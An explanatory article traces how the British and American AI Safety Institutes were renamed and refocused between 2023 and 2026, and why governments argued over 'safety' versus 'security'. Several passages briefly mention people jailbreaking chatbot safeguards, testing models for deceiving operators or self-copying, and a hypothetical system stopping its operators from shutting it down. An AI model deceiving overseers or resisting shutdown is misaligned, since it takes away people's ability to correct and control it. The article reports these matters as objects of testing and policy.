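# From "AI safety" to "AI security": renamed government institutes and changing company language

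## What "AI safety" and "AI security" meant before 2025

AI safety is a broad term for preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whether the harm comes from accidents, misuse or the system's own behaviour. In computing, AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, but governments have recently used the term to mean countering AI risks to national security and the public. The British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute in the autumn of 2023 to test the most advanced AI models. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name that June.

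### Accidents and attackers

Engineers have long distinguished safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with deliberate harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt a few characters, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum protects against accidents but not against Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and computes a new checksum. To stop Eve, Alice needs an authentication code, a number that nobody can compute without a secret key that she shares with Bob.

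Lin and colleagues apply this to AI, defining AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks. A system can have one without the other. A self-driving car may drive safely until someone hacks it, and a medical system may keep out every intruder but still harm patients because of a bias in its design.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) draw the line slightly differently in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They describe safety work as protecting the world from the system, and security work as protecting the system from hostile people. In their account, a safety engineer tries to minimise the average loss over the inputs that ordinary use produces, while a security engineer tries to minimise the maximum loss over all the inputs an attacker could choose. A fault that ordinary users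 trigger once in a million attempts barely changes the average, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time. Security researchers therefore tend to reject a defence as soon as one attack gets through, while a safety engineer may still find it well worth having because it prevents accidents.

Older industries built separate institutions on this difference. In aviation, safety means maintenance standards and operating procedures, and security means passenger screening and locked cockpit doors. In nuclear affairs, Qi and colleagues note, the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because the latter could expose weaknesses in its own systems. (Chinese and Russian have a single word for both ideas, which did not help the negotiators.)

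### How one word came to cover both

According to Lin and colleagues, the field called "AI safety" grew from worries in the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence. Its researchers wanted to protect humanity from a powerful system that might behave badly on its own, and they paid little attention to hackers. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, still concentrated on accidents and treated security as a neighbouring field.

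The distinction between AI safety and AI security then broke down, partly because people learned to get around chatbots' safeguards. Developers collect examples of forbidden requests and train their models to refuse them, which reduces accidental harm. But people soon learned to "jailbreak" the models by wording requests so that the models would not refuse, so preventing harm also meant considering attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) accordingly placed many security problems inside AI safety, while Thacker (2023), writing from the security side, made safety a part of security. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, an expert review that the British government had commissioned, included malicious use among its safety risks.

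Qi and colleagues thought the loose usage was risky because *security* might be neglected. Academics might call for "AI safety" rules and mean them to cover protection against attackers without saying so, while officials used to the older distinction wrote rules that left attackers out. Qi and colleagues could point to Touvron and colleagues' 2023 technical report on a language model, which had 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", and to a US National Science Foundation grant programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on defence against adversaries.

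Officials have mostly described AI risks by the kind of harm involved, and neither engineering definition quite fits that way of sorting them. Three kinds of harm matter here.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The system may work exactly as designed. For instance, someone with poor programming skills might describe a cyberattack in plain English and have a model write the code.

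Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Qi and colleagues describe a case, hypothetical at the time, in which a system learns to prevent its operators from shutting it down because a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task.

Social harms include bias, discrimination and misinformation, and can occur without a crime or an attack. For example, a hiring program trained on past decisions might rank women lower than equally qualified men, even though nobody told it to.

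Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, loss of control and bias are safety problems, because they can happen without anyone intending them, and much misuse is a security problem. The British government put all three under safety.

### The British institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023). The institute opened on 2 November, the last day of an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was built on the Frontier AI Taskforce, into which the government had put £100 million earlier that year. The taskforce's research team and chair, Ian Hogarth, moved to the new permanent body.

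In its press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised to explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "humanity losing control of AI completely". It called the latter extreme but most unlikely.

UK ministers told Parliament in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute's mission was to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Its three functions were testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its scope included both AI safety and AI security. "AI safety" meant understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which could be "deliberate or accidental" and physical, psychological, social or economic. "AI security" meant protecting AI models and systems from malicious actors who might disrupt,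 damage or steal them.

Under the government's definitions, a terrorist who asked a chatbot for help with a weapon was a problem of AI safety, because he was not attacking the chatbot, while a thief who copied the model's files was a problem of AI security. National security was therefore part of "AI safety" in Britain from the start. The government gave it as a reason for having a public institute, arguing that only governments held the sensitive knowledge that national security tests require, and it planned to draw on experts from the defence and national security community.

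The officials expected the first tests to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, meaning abilities that a malicious person could exploit, such as help with cybercrime, with biological or chemical science or with large disinformation campaigns.
- **Societal impacts**, including psychological effects, loss of privacy, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to trust in institutions. Some of this testing would have to wait until after a model's release, because it depended on data about how people used the model.
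- **System safety and security**, in which testers would attack a model's safeguards to find out how well they held. The government conceded that existing safeguards could not stop a determined person.
- **Loss of control**, for which testers would look for the ability to deceive human operators, to make copies of itself without help or to adapt when people tried to intervene. They might also track whether AI systems could help to build more powerful ones.

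The government included the second item deliberately. After the summit, Matt Clifford, who had worked on it for the government, appeared before a House of Commons committee. The chair asked him whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," he replied, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. He reasoned that AI systems would spread into most social and economic processes, so anything that endangered the public or threatened social harms fell under AI safety. That definition is broad, and a later minister might understandably want a narrower one, but it was the government's official definition in 2023.

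### The American institute

The American institute began with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October. In it, he warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", eliminate jobs, weaken competition and threaten national security. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

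The American institute's stated mandate was about as wide as the British one's. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it would develop standards for the "safety, security, and testing" of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers a place to study emerging risks and "address known impacts". The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also lists mitigating algorithmic discrimination among the institute's tasks.

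Even at the time, people disagreed about how broadly to define AI safety. Qi and colleagues mention a National AI Advisory Committee panel at which some speakers objected to expanded definitions and others answered that a narrow scope would make safety objectives impossible to meet. The panel took place in or before 2024, under the administration that had chosen the word "safety".

In practice the institute focused on some of its risks more than others. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its work in a July 2024 conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She said existing regulators already had authority over the use of AI in lending or hiring. Her own staff concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They had just released draft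 guidance for developers of these models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. The guidance was about deliberate misuse, much of which would also fit the work of an institute with "security" in its name. It covered faked images of events that never happened, stronger cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons.

The institute relied on a consortium for outside expertise, which the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced on 8 February 2024. It started with more than 200 members, according to NIST, including companies, universities, non-profit groups and state and local governments. Verdict reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta joined, along with banks such as JPMorgan Chase. Government Technology named Carnegie Mellon University among the academic members. By July the consortium had 280 members, according to Kelly. The members were to help write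 guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), measuring what models can do and watermarking synthetic content.

### Testing by consent

Neither institute could block the release of a model. The British government wrote in 2023 that its institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Kelly called the American institute "not a regulatory organization", and its guidance consisted of recommendations.

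Kelly expected the recommendations to work through the market, because companies that make trustworthy products attract customers. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen of CSIS, imagined a bank's technology chief reading the guidance and then asking Google or Microsoft whether they followed it, and Kelly agreed that this was the idea. This approach is reasonable for harms that fall on the customer but weaker for harms that fall on everybody else, since the bank has no special reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon.

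Access to the models also depended on consent. On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, study their capabilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the British institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

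The US and UK institutes, both abbreviated AISI, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. They described the work in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In December they reported on OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests on an early version of o1, and the two shared their first findings with OpenAI before the release. In a disclaimer to the report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether the system was safe.

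The only compulsory part of the American scheme lay outside the institute. Biden's order required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times what the largest models on the market in mid-2024 had used, and to report their red-teaming results. Companies did not have to wait for permission. Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was responsible for the reporting requirement and had not finished the rules when Kelly spoke. By the end of January 2025, a new administration had revoked the order. It also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

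## Britain's renaming and the claim that the work would not change

Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. Kyle was technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's Conservatives the previous summer. The new American administration had revoked Biden's order a few weeks before the announcement. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* noted that Britain and the United States had also refused, days earlier, to sign an agreement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. In Brooksl's report for the broadcaster ITN, Kyle said that he was very concerned about national security issues in the most advanced AI and that the Paris text had not dealt with them.

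The government explained the change in a press release and a speech that day. On 24 February Kyle made a written statement to Parliament and sent a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. The four texts share many sentences, so their differences are easy to spot.

### What the institute would and would not study

According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". The government gave four examples, all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle repeated the list almost word for word in his statement and his letter.

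The government also announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. The statement seems to describe how the institute already worked, although the press release had sounded like a decision about the future. If the institute had never concentrated on bias, the government announced nothing new on this point.

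Freedom of speech is an odd thing to exclude, since it was not among the testing areas the government set out in 2023. The closest were disinformation campaigns, manipulation and effects on democracy. Kyle did not explain whether the institute was now supposed to drop those too.

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would study crime jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, the government had said it would outlaw possessing AI tools optimised for this purpose.

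The government also promised closer work with three security bodies:

- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is the Ministry of Defence's research organisation
- the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security
- the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

Some of this cooperation was already under way. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "continue to work closely" with partners across government, and that its scientists were collaborating with the defence laboratory on AI capabilities that could be used for both peaceful and hostile purposes.

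Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", an instruction missing from the press release. An open model is one whose files anybody can download. Kyle told Parliament that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that the government needed to scrutinise everybody's models. The 2023 plan had already included open models.

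The government tied security to economic growth. Kyle argued in Munich that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, and promised that the institute's tests would not keep products off the market. The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

### Risks from the models themselves

The press release does not mention AI systems acting outside human direction. Every harm it describes is caused by people, and Kyle promises to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". Loss of control had been one of the four areas for testing in 2023, and anyone who read only the press release could reasonably have concluded that the government had dropped it along with bias.

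In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, delivered on the day of the renaming, Kyle said the institute's scientists still wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control". He listed this directly after weapons and cyber-attacks when describing their work. He also said they had found that in 2024 AI models performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined. He thought these capabilities would almost certainly improve, and he expected new risks from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with only limited human instruction.

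Kyle then cited a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. He said that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic", particularly with artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Earlier in the speech he had rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

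The statement and the letter both include the passage on Bengio's report, nearly word for word, but Kyle left out the sentence about catastrophe and did not list human control among the institute's areas of focus. In both texts the passage comes towards the end, after weapons and fraud, and describes a risk of "tomorrow" that the country must not ignore. Kyle did tell Parliament that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

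I would not read the omission of loss of control from the press release as a change of policy, given what Kyle said on the same day. But it probably affected how people understood the renaming, because journalists work from press releases. Computer Weekly's article followed this one closely and also omitted loss of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* called the announcement a "pivot" towards risks such as cyber-attacks and fraud. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a broader role, in which the institute would monitor fraud and child sexual abuse as well as existential risks. The institute itself still included developers losing control of their systems among the possible ["security risks"](#) it worked on.

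 In a post published after the renaming, the AI Security Institute outlined technical work on both misuse and loss of control.

### The case for the new name

Kyle never laid out his argument in one place, but it has three premises:

1. The institute had always concentrated on security.
2. Other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination.
3. The public expected a body like this one to work on security.

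If all three are true, the new name describes the institute better than the old one did, and the country loses nothing by the change.

Kyle stated the first premise in Parliament, saying that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He told ITN that he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", which suggests that the old name had misled people. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed in the press release that its "focus from the start has been on security". Hogarth had been in charge since the taskforce and knew the work well, but a quotation in a government press release is not independent evidence. At the launch in November 2023, he had spoken of work to "advance AI safety" and had not mentioned security. The two statements are compatible, because the government's definition of AI safety at the time included most threats to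 national security.

Kyle named two programmes to support the second premise. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people who develop solutions to bias and discrimination, including ones that address how people use the software as well as the software itself. The department's work on AI assurance is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly. Kyle did not claim that either programme tested frontier models, or that it had the access to unreleased models that companies gave the institute. His examples show that the department still worked on bias, but not who, if anyone, would run the bias tests that the government had planned for the institute.

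The third premise is the weakest. Kyle wrote to Onwurah that the change matched "public expectations" and said in Munich that it matched what most people would expect, but he cited no survey either time. What people expect of an institute also depends partly on its name. Someone who hears of an "AI Safety Institute" may well expect it to check whether a hiring program discriminates.

Kyle made a better argument in passing when he said in Munich that the institute's staff were scientists, "not politicians – nor should they be", and so should not decide what counts as bias. People disagree about what makes a decision fair, and there is a good case for leaving that to elected politicians. But a scientist can measure how often a model ranks women below equally qualified men without deciding how large a gap the law should tolerate. The institute already treated weapons in much the same way, measuring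 what a model could do and leaving others to decide whether to release it. Kyle's argument applies to ruling on bias, which the institute had no power to do anyway, and is a poor reason to stop the institute from measuring it.

### Was the focus always on security?

The government's own 2023 mandate contradicts the first premise, at least as Kyle worded it, because it included work on social harms, very little of which is security in any ordinary sense. The planned subjects for testing included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The government also said the institute might develop techniques to find bias in training data, find ways to measure the diffuse effects of AI on society, or try to reduce the "filter bubble" effect, in which a personalised assistant mostly shows people what they already like or believe. Its tests of social harms would build on the work of outside groups such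 as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society.

Before the renaming, social harms appeared in the institute's descriptions of its work as well as in its plans. Kyle could dismiss the plans alone, since an institute can have a broad mandate and spend nearly all its time on a small part of it. In its account of its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute referred to a government paper in which societal impacts was one of three key areas of risk. On its first anniversary, a few months before Kyle's announcement, the institute listed the subjects of its tests as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and "the impacts on society".

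Most of that list fits under security as Kyle used the word, and society comes last, so he could fairly have said that the institute had *mostly* worked on security. The natural way to prove the stronger claim would have been to give figures for how its staff had divided their time, but neither he nor Hogarth did so.

Kyle's claim that the "work of the AI Security Institute won't change" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the press release, which described a "reset", a "revitalised" institute and a new team. Perhaps he meant that the existing teams would carry on while others joined them. Even if so, the institute's freedom to take up new subjects had changed. In 2023 the government had expected the institute's areas of interest to expand as it grew, and social harms were one obvious direction. After February 2025 it could still expand, but ministers had told it to take on work on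 crime and move away from bias.

### The criminal misuse team

The criminal misuse team was the clearest change in the work. The 2023 testing plan had mentioned cybercrime, but not fraud or images of child abuse. In July 2025, five months after the announcement, UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the institute was still advertising for someone to lead the team's work.

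The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* explains what the team was supposed to do. The team first asks at which stages of a crime AI would help the criminal most, whether by improving his methods or by letting him reach more victims. Researchers then test how much the models actually help. Subject experts pose as criminals and try to get a model's help, and the institute uses their attempts to help design automated tests. The team also searches anonymised records of AI use for signs of misuse, and it planned to examine consumer apps built on the models, such as image editors. Finally, it studies possible remedies, either in the model or in the way a company releases it.

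The institute was especially worried about realistic audio and video, which criminals can use to impersonate people, and about agents that could keep a criminal scheme running without supervision. Kyle had said in Munich that attackers used live deepfakes, or AI-generated likenesses, to pose as bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million.

Criminal misuse became one of the risk areas in the AI Security Institute's research agenda, alongside autonomous systems and the influence of AI on people's views. The agenda describes child sexual abuse material as an "emerging area". The institute and the child safety organisation Thorn later published practical steps for tackling it, aimed at AI developers and the services that host their models. Testing whether a model can generate such images is difficult because a successful test produces illegal material. According to the AI Security Institute's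 *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the institute's work also helped to shape legislation that would let authorised organisations run these tests under strict conditions.

### "Safety" returns to official language

In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute still had "security" in its name, but the government was again using the word "safety" freely. On its home page that October, the institute said that governments must help ensure that advanced AI is "safe, secure and beneficial", and called itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to this goal. In 2023 it had been described as the first focused on "advanced AI safety". The institute now described its job as evaluating risks to "national security and public safety" and working on solutions, including safeguards, methods of controlling AI systems, and alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals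 its developers and users intend).

In November the AI Security Institute listed examples of its research on a separate page about the organisation. Cyber misuse came first, followed by safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and the resilience of society. Criminal misuse, the main addition of 2025, was not on the list, but the list gave only examples, so the omission does not mean that the criminal misuse team had closed. Hogarth was still chair, and the institute had £66 million a year to spend.

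Ministers and officials had begun to use "safety" and "security" as a pair. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), a Cabinet Office notice of 23 September, describes Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, as supporting Britain's leadership on "AI safety and security". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, used the same phrase in the notice. He used it again the following month when commenting on a new laboratory for biological threats in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), although the Treasury listed the spending under the heading "AI Security".

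On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and he proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was responding partly to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by de Zoete and Burnikell, two of the institute's directors. They warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*) and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Loss of control, which the government had left out of its press release 21 months earlier, was now the prime minister's main concern about AI.

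The word "safety" returned without the earlier attention to bias. Burnham wanted countries to agree that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. He also asked for openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". He did not list discrimination, which Clifford had told MPs in 2023 was a safety risk.

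## The American renamings and the case against the word "safety"

The American institute changed its name twice, and neither new name contained the word "security". The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The phrase "from safety to security" therefore fits the British renaming but only half fits the American one, which replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation". Security appeared only in the description of the centre's work.

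The two governments also gave different reasons for the new names. Kyle said "security" described what the British institute already did. The American administration objected to what governments and companies had done in the name of safety, and had been objecting for some time before the first renaming.

### From a campaign promise to Vance's speech

In their 2024 platform the Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI. They accused him of hindering innovation and imposing "radical left-wing ideas", according to The National, and said they wanted AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Donald Trump repealed the order in January 2025, soon after taking office. On 23 January, according to NIST, he signed his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias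 or engineered social agendas" (quoted in Smith, 2025).

JD Vance, the vice president, made the fullest case against "safety" at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, three days before Kyle announced the British institute's new name. He told the delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He said the future would be won by building power stations and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

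Vance also distrusted the companies that asked for safety rules. He said that when a "massive incumbent" wants regulation, governments ought to ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. The question is sensible because a rule that costs every developer the same amount is a far greater burden on a small company than on a large one. A dominant company can therefore gain an advantage from a rule even though it must also comply.

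Vance also complained about restrictions on speech. He accepted stopping a predator from reaching a child online, but called it "something quite different" to keep adults from opinions that a government regards as misinformation. He accused governments, businesses and non-profit groups of using AI to advance unpopular social agendas, citing image generators that showed George Washington as black. He promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' right to free speech.

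Near the end of the speech, however, as quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), Vance said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to keep hostile governments from acquiring dangerous capabilities. He thus wanted less of what he called safety and a good deal of what most people would call security. The institute's new mission reflected the same preference four months later.

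Supporters saw the speech as a correction. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* contrasted it with earlier summits, where "anti-innovation interest groups" had tried to slow or pause AI development. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, interpreted Vance as telling Europe to give up a "regressive overemphasis on AI safety".

Gregory Allen, who had interviewed Elizabeth Kelly at CSIS the year before, was less happy. He told Shivaram (2025) that there was some reason to worry about overregulation, but that throwing out work on "safety and security issues" altogether could give China a chance to lead. The administration later kept only the security work.

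### The instruction to NIST's research partners

The institute's language began to change before its name did. In early March 2025, according to Biometric Update, NIST sent the members of its consortium an updated research agreement, the contract under which outside organisations work with the institute. Smith, who credits Wired with the story, writes that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also asked them to prioritise reducing ideological bias, to "enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The Republican platform had also used the phrase "human flourishing".

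Accounts of this instruction differ. Biometric Update reported that NIST told its partners to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. That goes much further than Smith's version, in which the terms were taken off a list of skills. Under Smith's version, a university could join and still study AI safety, though it would have less reason to mention this in its application. Smith's version is more cautious and probably the better one to rely on, though she was repeating another outlet's report.

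NIST's own documents are consistent with this account but don't prove it. When NIST first invited organisations to join the consortium, it sought expertise in "responsible AI", among other areas, and asked members to help "enable safe and trustworthy AI". By July 2026, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the members' amended agreement referred instead to promoting "innovative and secure development and use of AI".

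*Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, April 2025) reported that the president's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. The directive was awkward for NIST, which had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics. NIST had previously encouraged its partners to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs. Now it wanted them to reduce *ideological* bias, which also concerns what models say. The administration objected to political influence over AI, but its directive gave the scientists a political priority too.

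### Lutnick's statement

Howard Lutnick, who became commerce secretary that February, had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing and said that it had "some of the greatest scientists in the world". Fortune (2025) contrasted this praise with possible job cuts that would gut the institute.

On 3 June he announced he would turn the institute into CAISI, which would stay within NIST. He gave his reasons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). For too long, he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while making sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

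Vance had criticised rules made in the name of safety, whereas Lutnick said the pretext was *national security*, which he then made the main purpose of the centre's tests. Perhaps he meant that the previous administration had stretched national security to justify rules about other things. That would make his statement consistent, and similar to what Vance had said about safety. But Lutnick did not say which rules he had in mind or give an example of censorship.

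His positive case is easier to follow. Better AI would strengthen both the economy and national security, so a government office that helped the industry to develop it would serve both. Companies would have a single "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. The department gave CAISI six tasks:

- to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry to write voluntary standards
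- to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security
- to assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden means of access or control)
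- to develop test methods and carry out evaluations with other parts of the government, including the defence, energy and intelligence agencies
- to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

CAISI's tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement mentions security repeatedly in its list of six tasks for the institute, but uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name, outside that list.

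This answers half of Allen's worry. The administration had not abandoned testing for dangerous capabilities, and it had told the centre to study Chinese and other foreign models. A short list of demonstrable risks is also defensible, because a small organisation can test properly for only a few dangers. But that is a reason to set priorities, and it would have applied just as well to a body called the AI Safety Institute. Kelly had made much the same choice in 2024 when she left lending and hiring to existing regulators.

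### What the institute had required of companies

The institute had no power to impose standards on companies, since its guidance was advisory and its agreements with them were not binding. Lutnick's promise to free innovators nonetheless implies that its standards had been limiting them.

If the 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 had produced alarming results, the American institute could have urged OpenAI to delay the release but could not have ordered it to. OpenAI would have broken none of the institute's rules by ignoring the advice, or by refusing to give the institute access to the model in the first place.

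The closest thing to a regulation was the reporting requirement in Biden's order. It was binding, but a different part of the Commerce Department was responsible for it. Trump had also repealed the order more than four months before Lutnick spoke in June 2025, so little regulation remained to lift.

The charge of censorship is harder to test because neither Vance nor Lutnick connected it to anything the institute had done. Vance's examples were European internet law and the products of private companies. The institute had worked on faked images and on watermarks for AI-generated content, and its consortium had encouraged research on biased outputs. Someone worried about censorship might dislike all three, but studying an output is different from forbidding it, and the institute could not make a company remove a sentence from a chatbot's answer.

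A defender of Lutnick could fairly reply that voluntary standards are often less voluntary than they look. Kelly herself had counted on pressure from customers. A start-up that could not afford to document its compliance might lose a contract to Google or Microsoft without any regulator being involved. Vance's suspicion of large companies also applies here, since they can send more people to the meetings where standards are developed.

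This argument counts equally against CAISI, which has "standards" in its name and the job of helping industry write them. Changing the name does not make a voluntary standard any easier for a start-up to meet. Lutnick did change the subject of the standards, by concentrating them on security and saying nothing about discrimination or other social harms. One can defend that decision on its merits, but it has little to do with freeing companies from rules, since the institute never made any.

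At the time, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the renamed institute's primary role appeared "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with companies and help develop voluntary standards. FedScoop was right about the methods, but the aims had changed more. An institute founded to make AI safe and trustworthy now also had to resist foreign regulation and promote American dominance of technical standards.

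### The consortium loses "Safety"

The consortium that advised the institute kept its old name for almost another year. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, dropping "Safety" without replacing it. NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals". The group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI technology. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traced the change to a recommendation in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

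It is hard to say how much the consortium's work changed, because little was known about it. FedScoop found that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. In May NIST said the consortium would continue "some" of its earlier work, and by July it was saying "much" of it. NIST also expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests the consortium had not been very active.

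The new task groups suggest that the organisation was still concerned about danger, and much of their work would have fitted under the old name. NIST restarted an earlier group on chemical and biological security, and another group was to develop tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Others would work on evaluation methods, draft standards for testing, and templates for documenting models and data. There was even a group on bias and other flaws in language models, though its purpose was to make the models dependable for intelligence analysts.

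NIST was stricter about what members could say. Under the amended agreement, they may describe their role in public only in a short approved statement, and NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond it. Members must also send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance. NIST probably wants to stop companies from advertising a government endorsement, which the approved statement disclaims. These are still firm restrictions on speech, and they came from a government that had complained of censorship when it renamed the institute.

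### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The administration next replaced the term "AI". On 22 September 2026, according to MeriTalk, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". A week later he said, "It's not artificial. It's very powerful," and the same day he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI".

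The full text of the order appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies must use the new terms in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and public communications, as far as the law allows. They do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents. Trump also declared a policy that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting.

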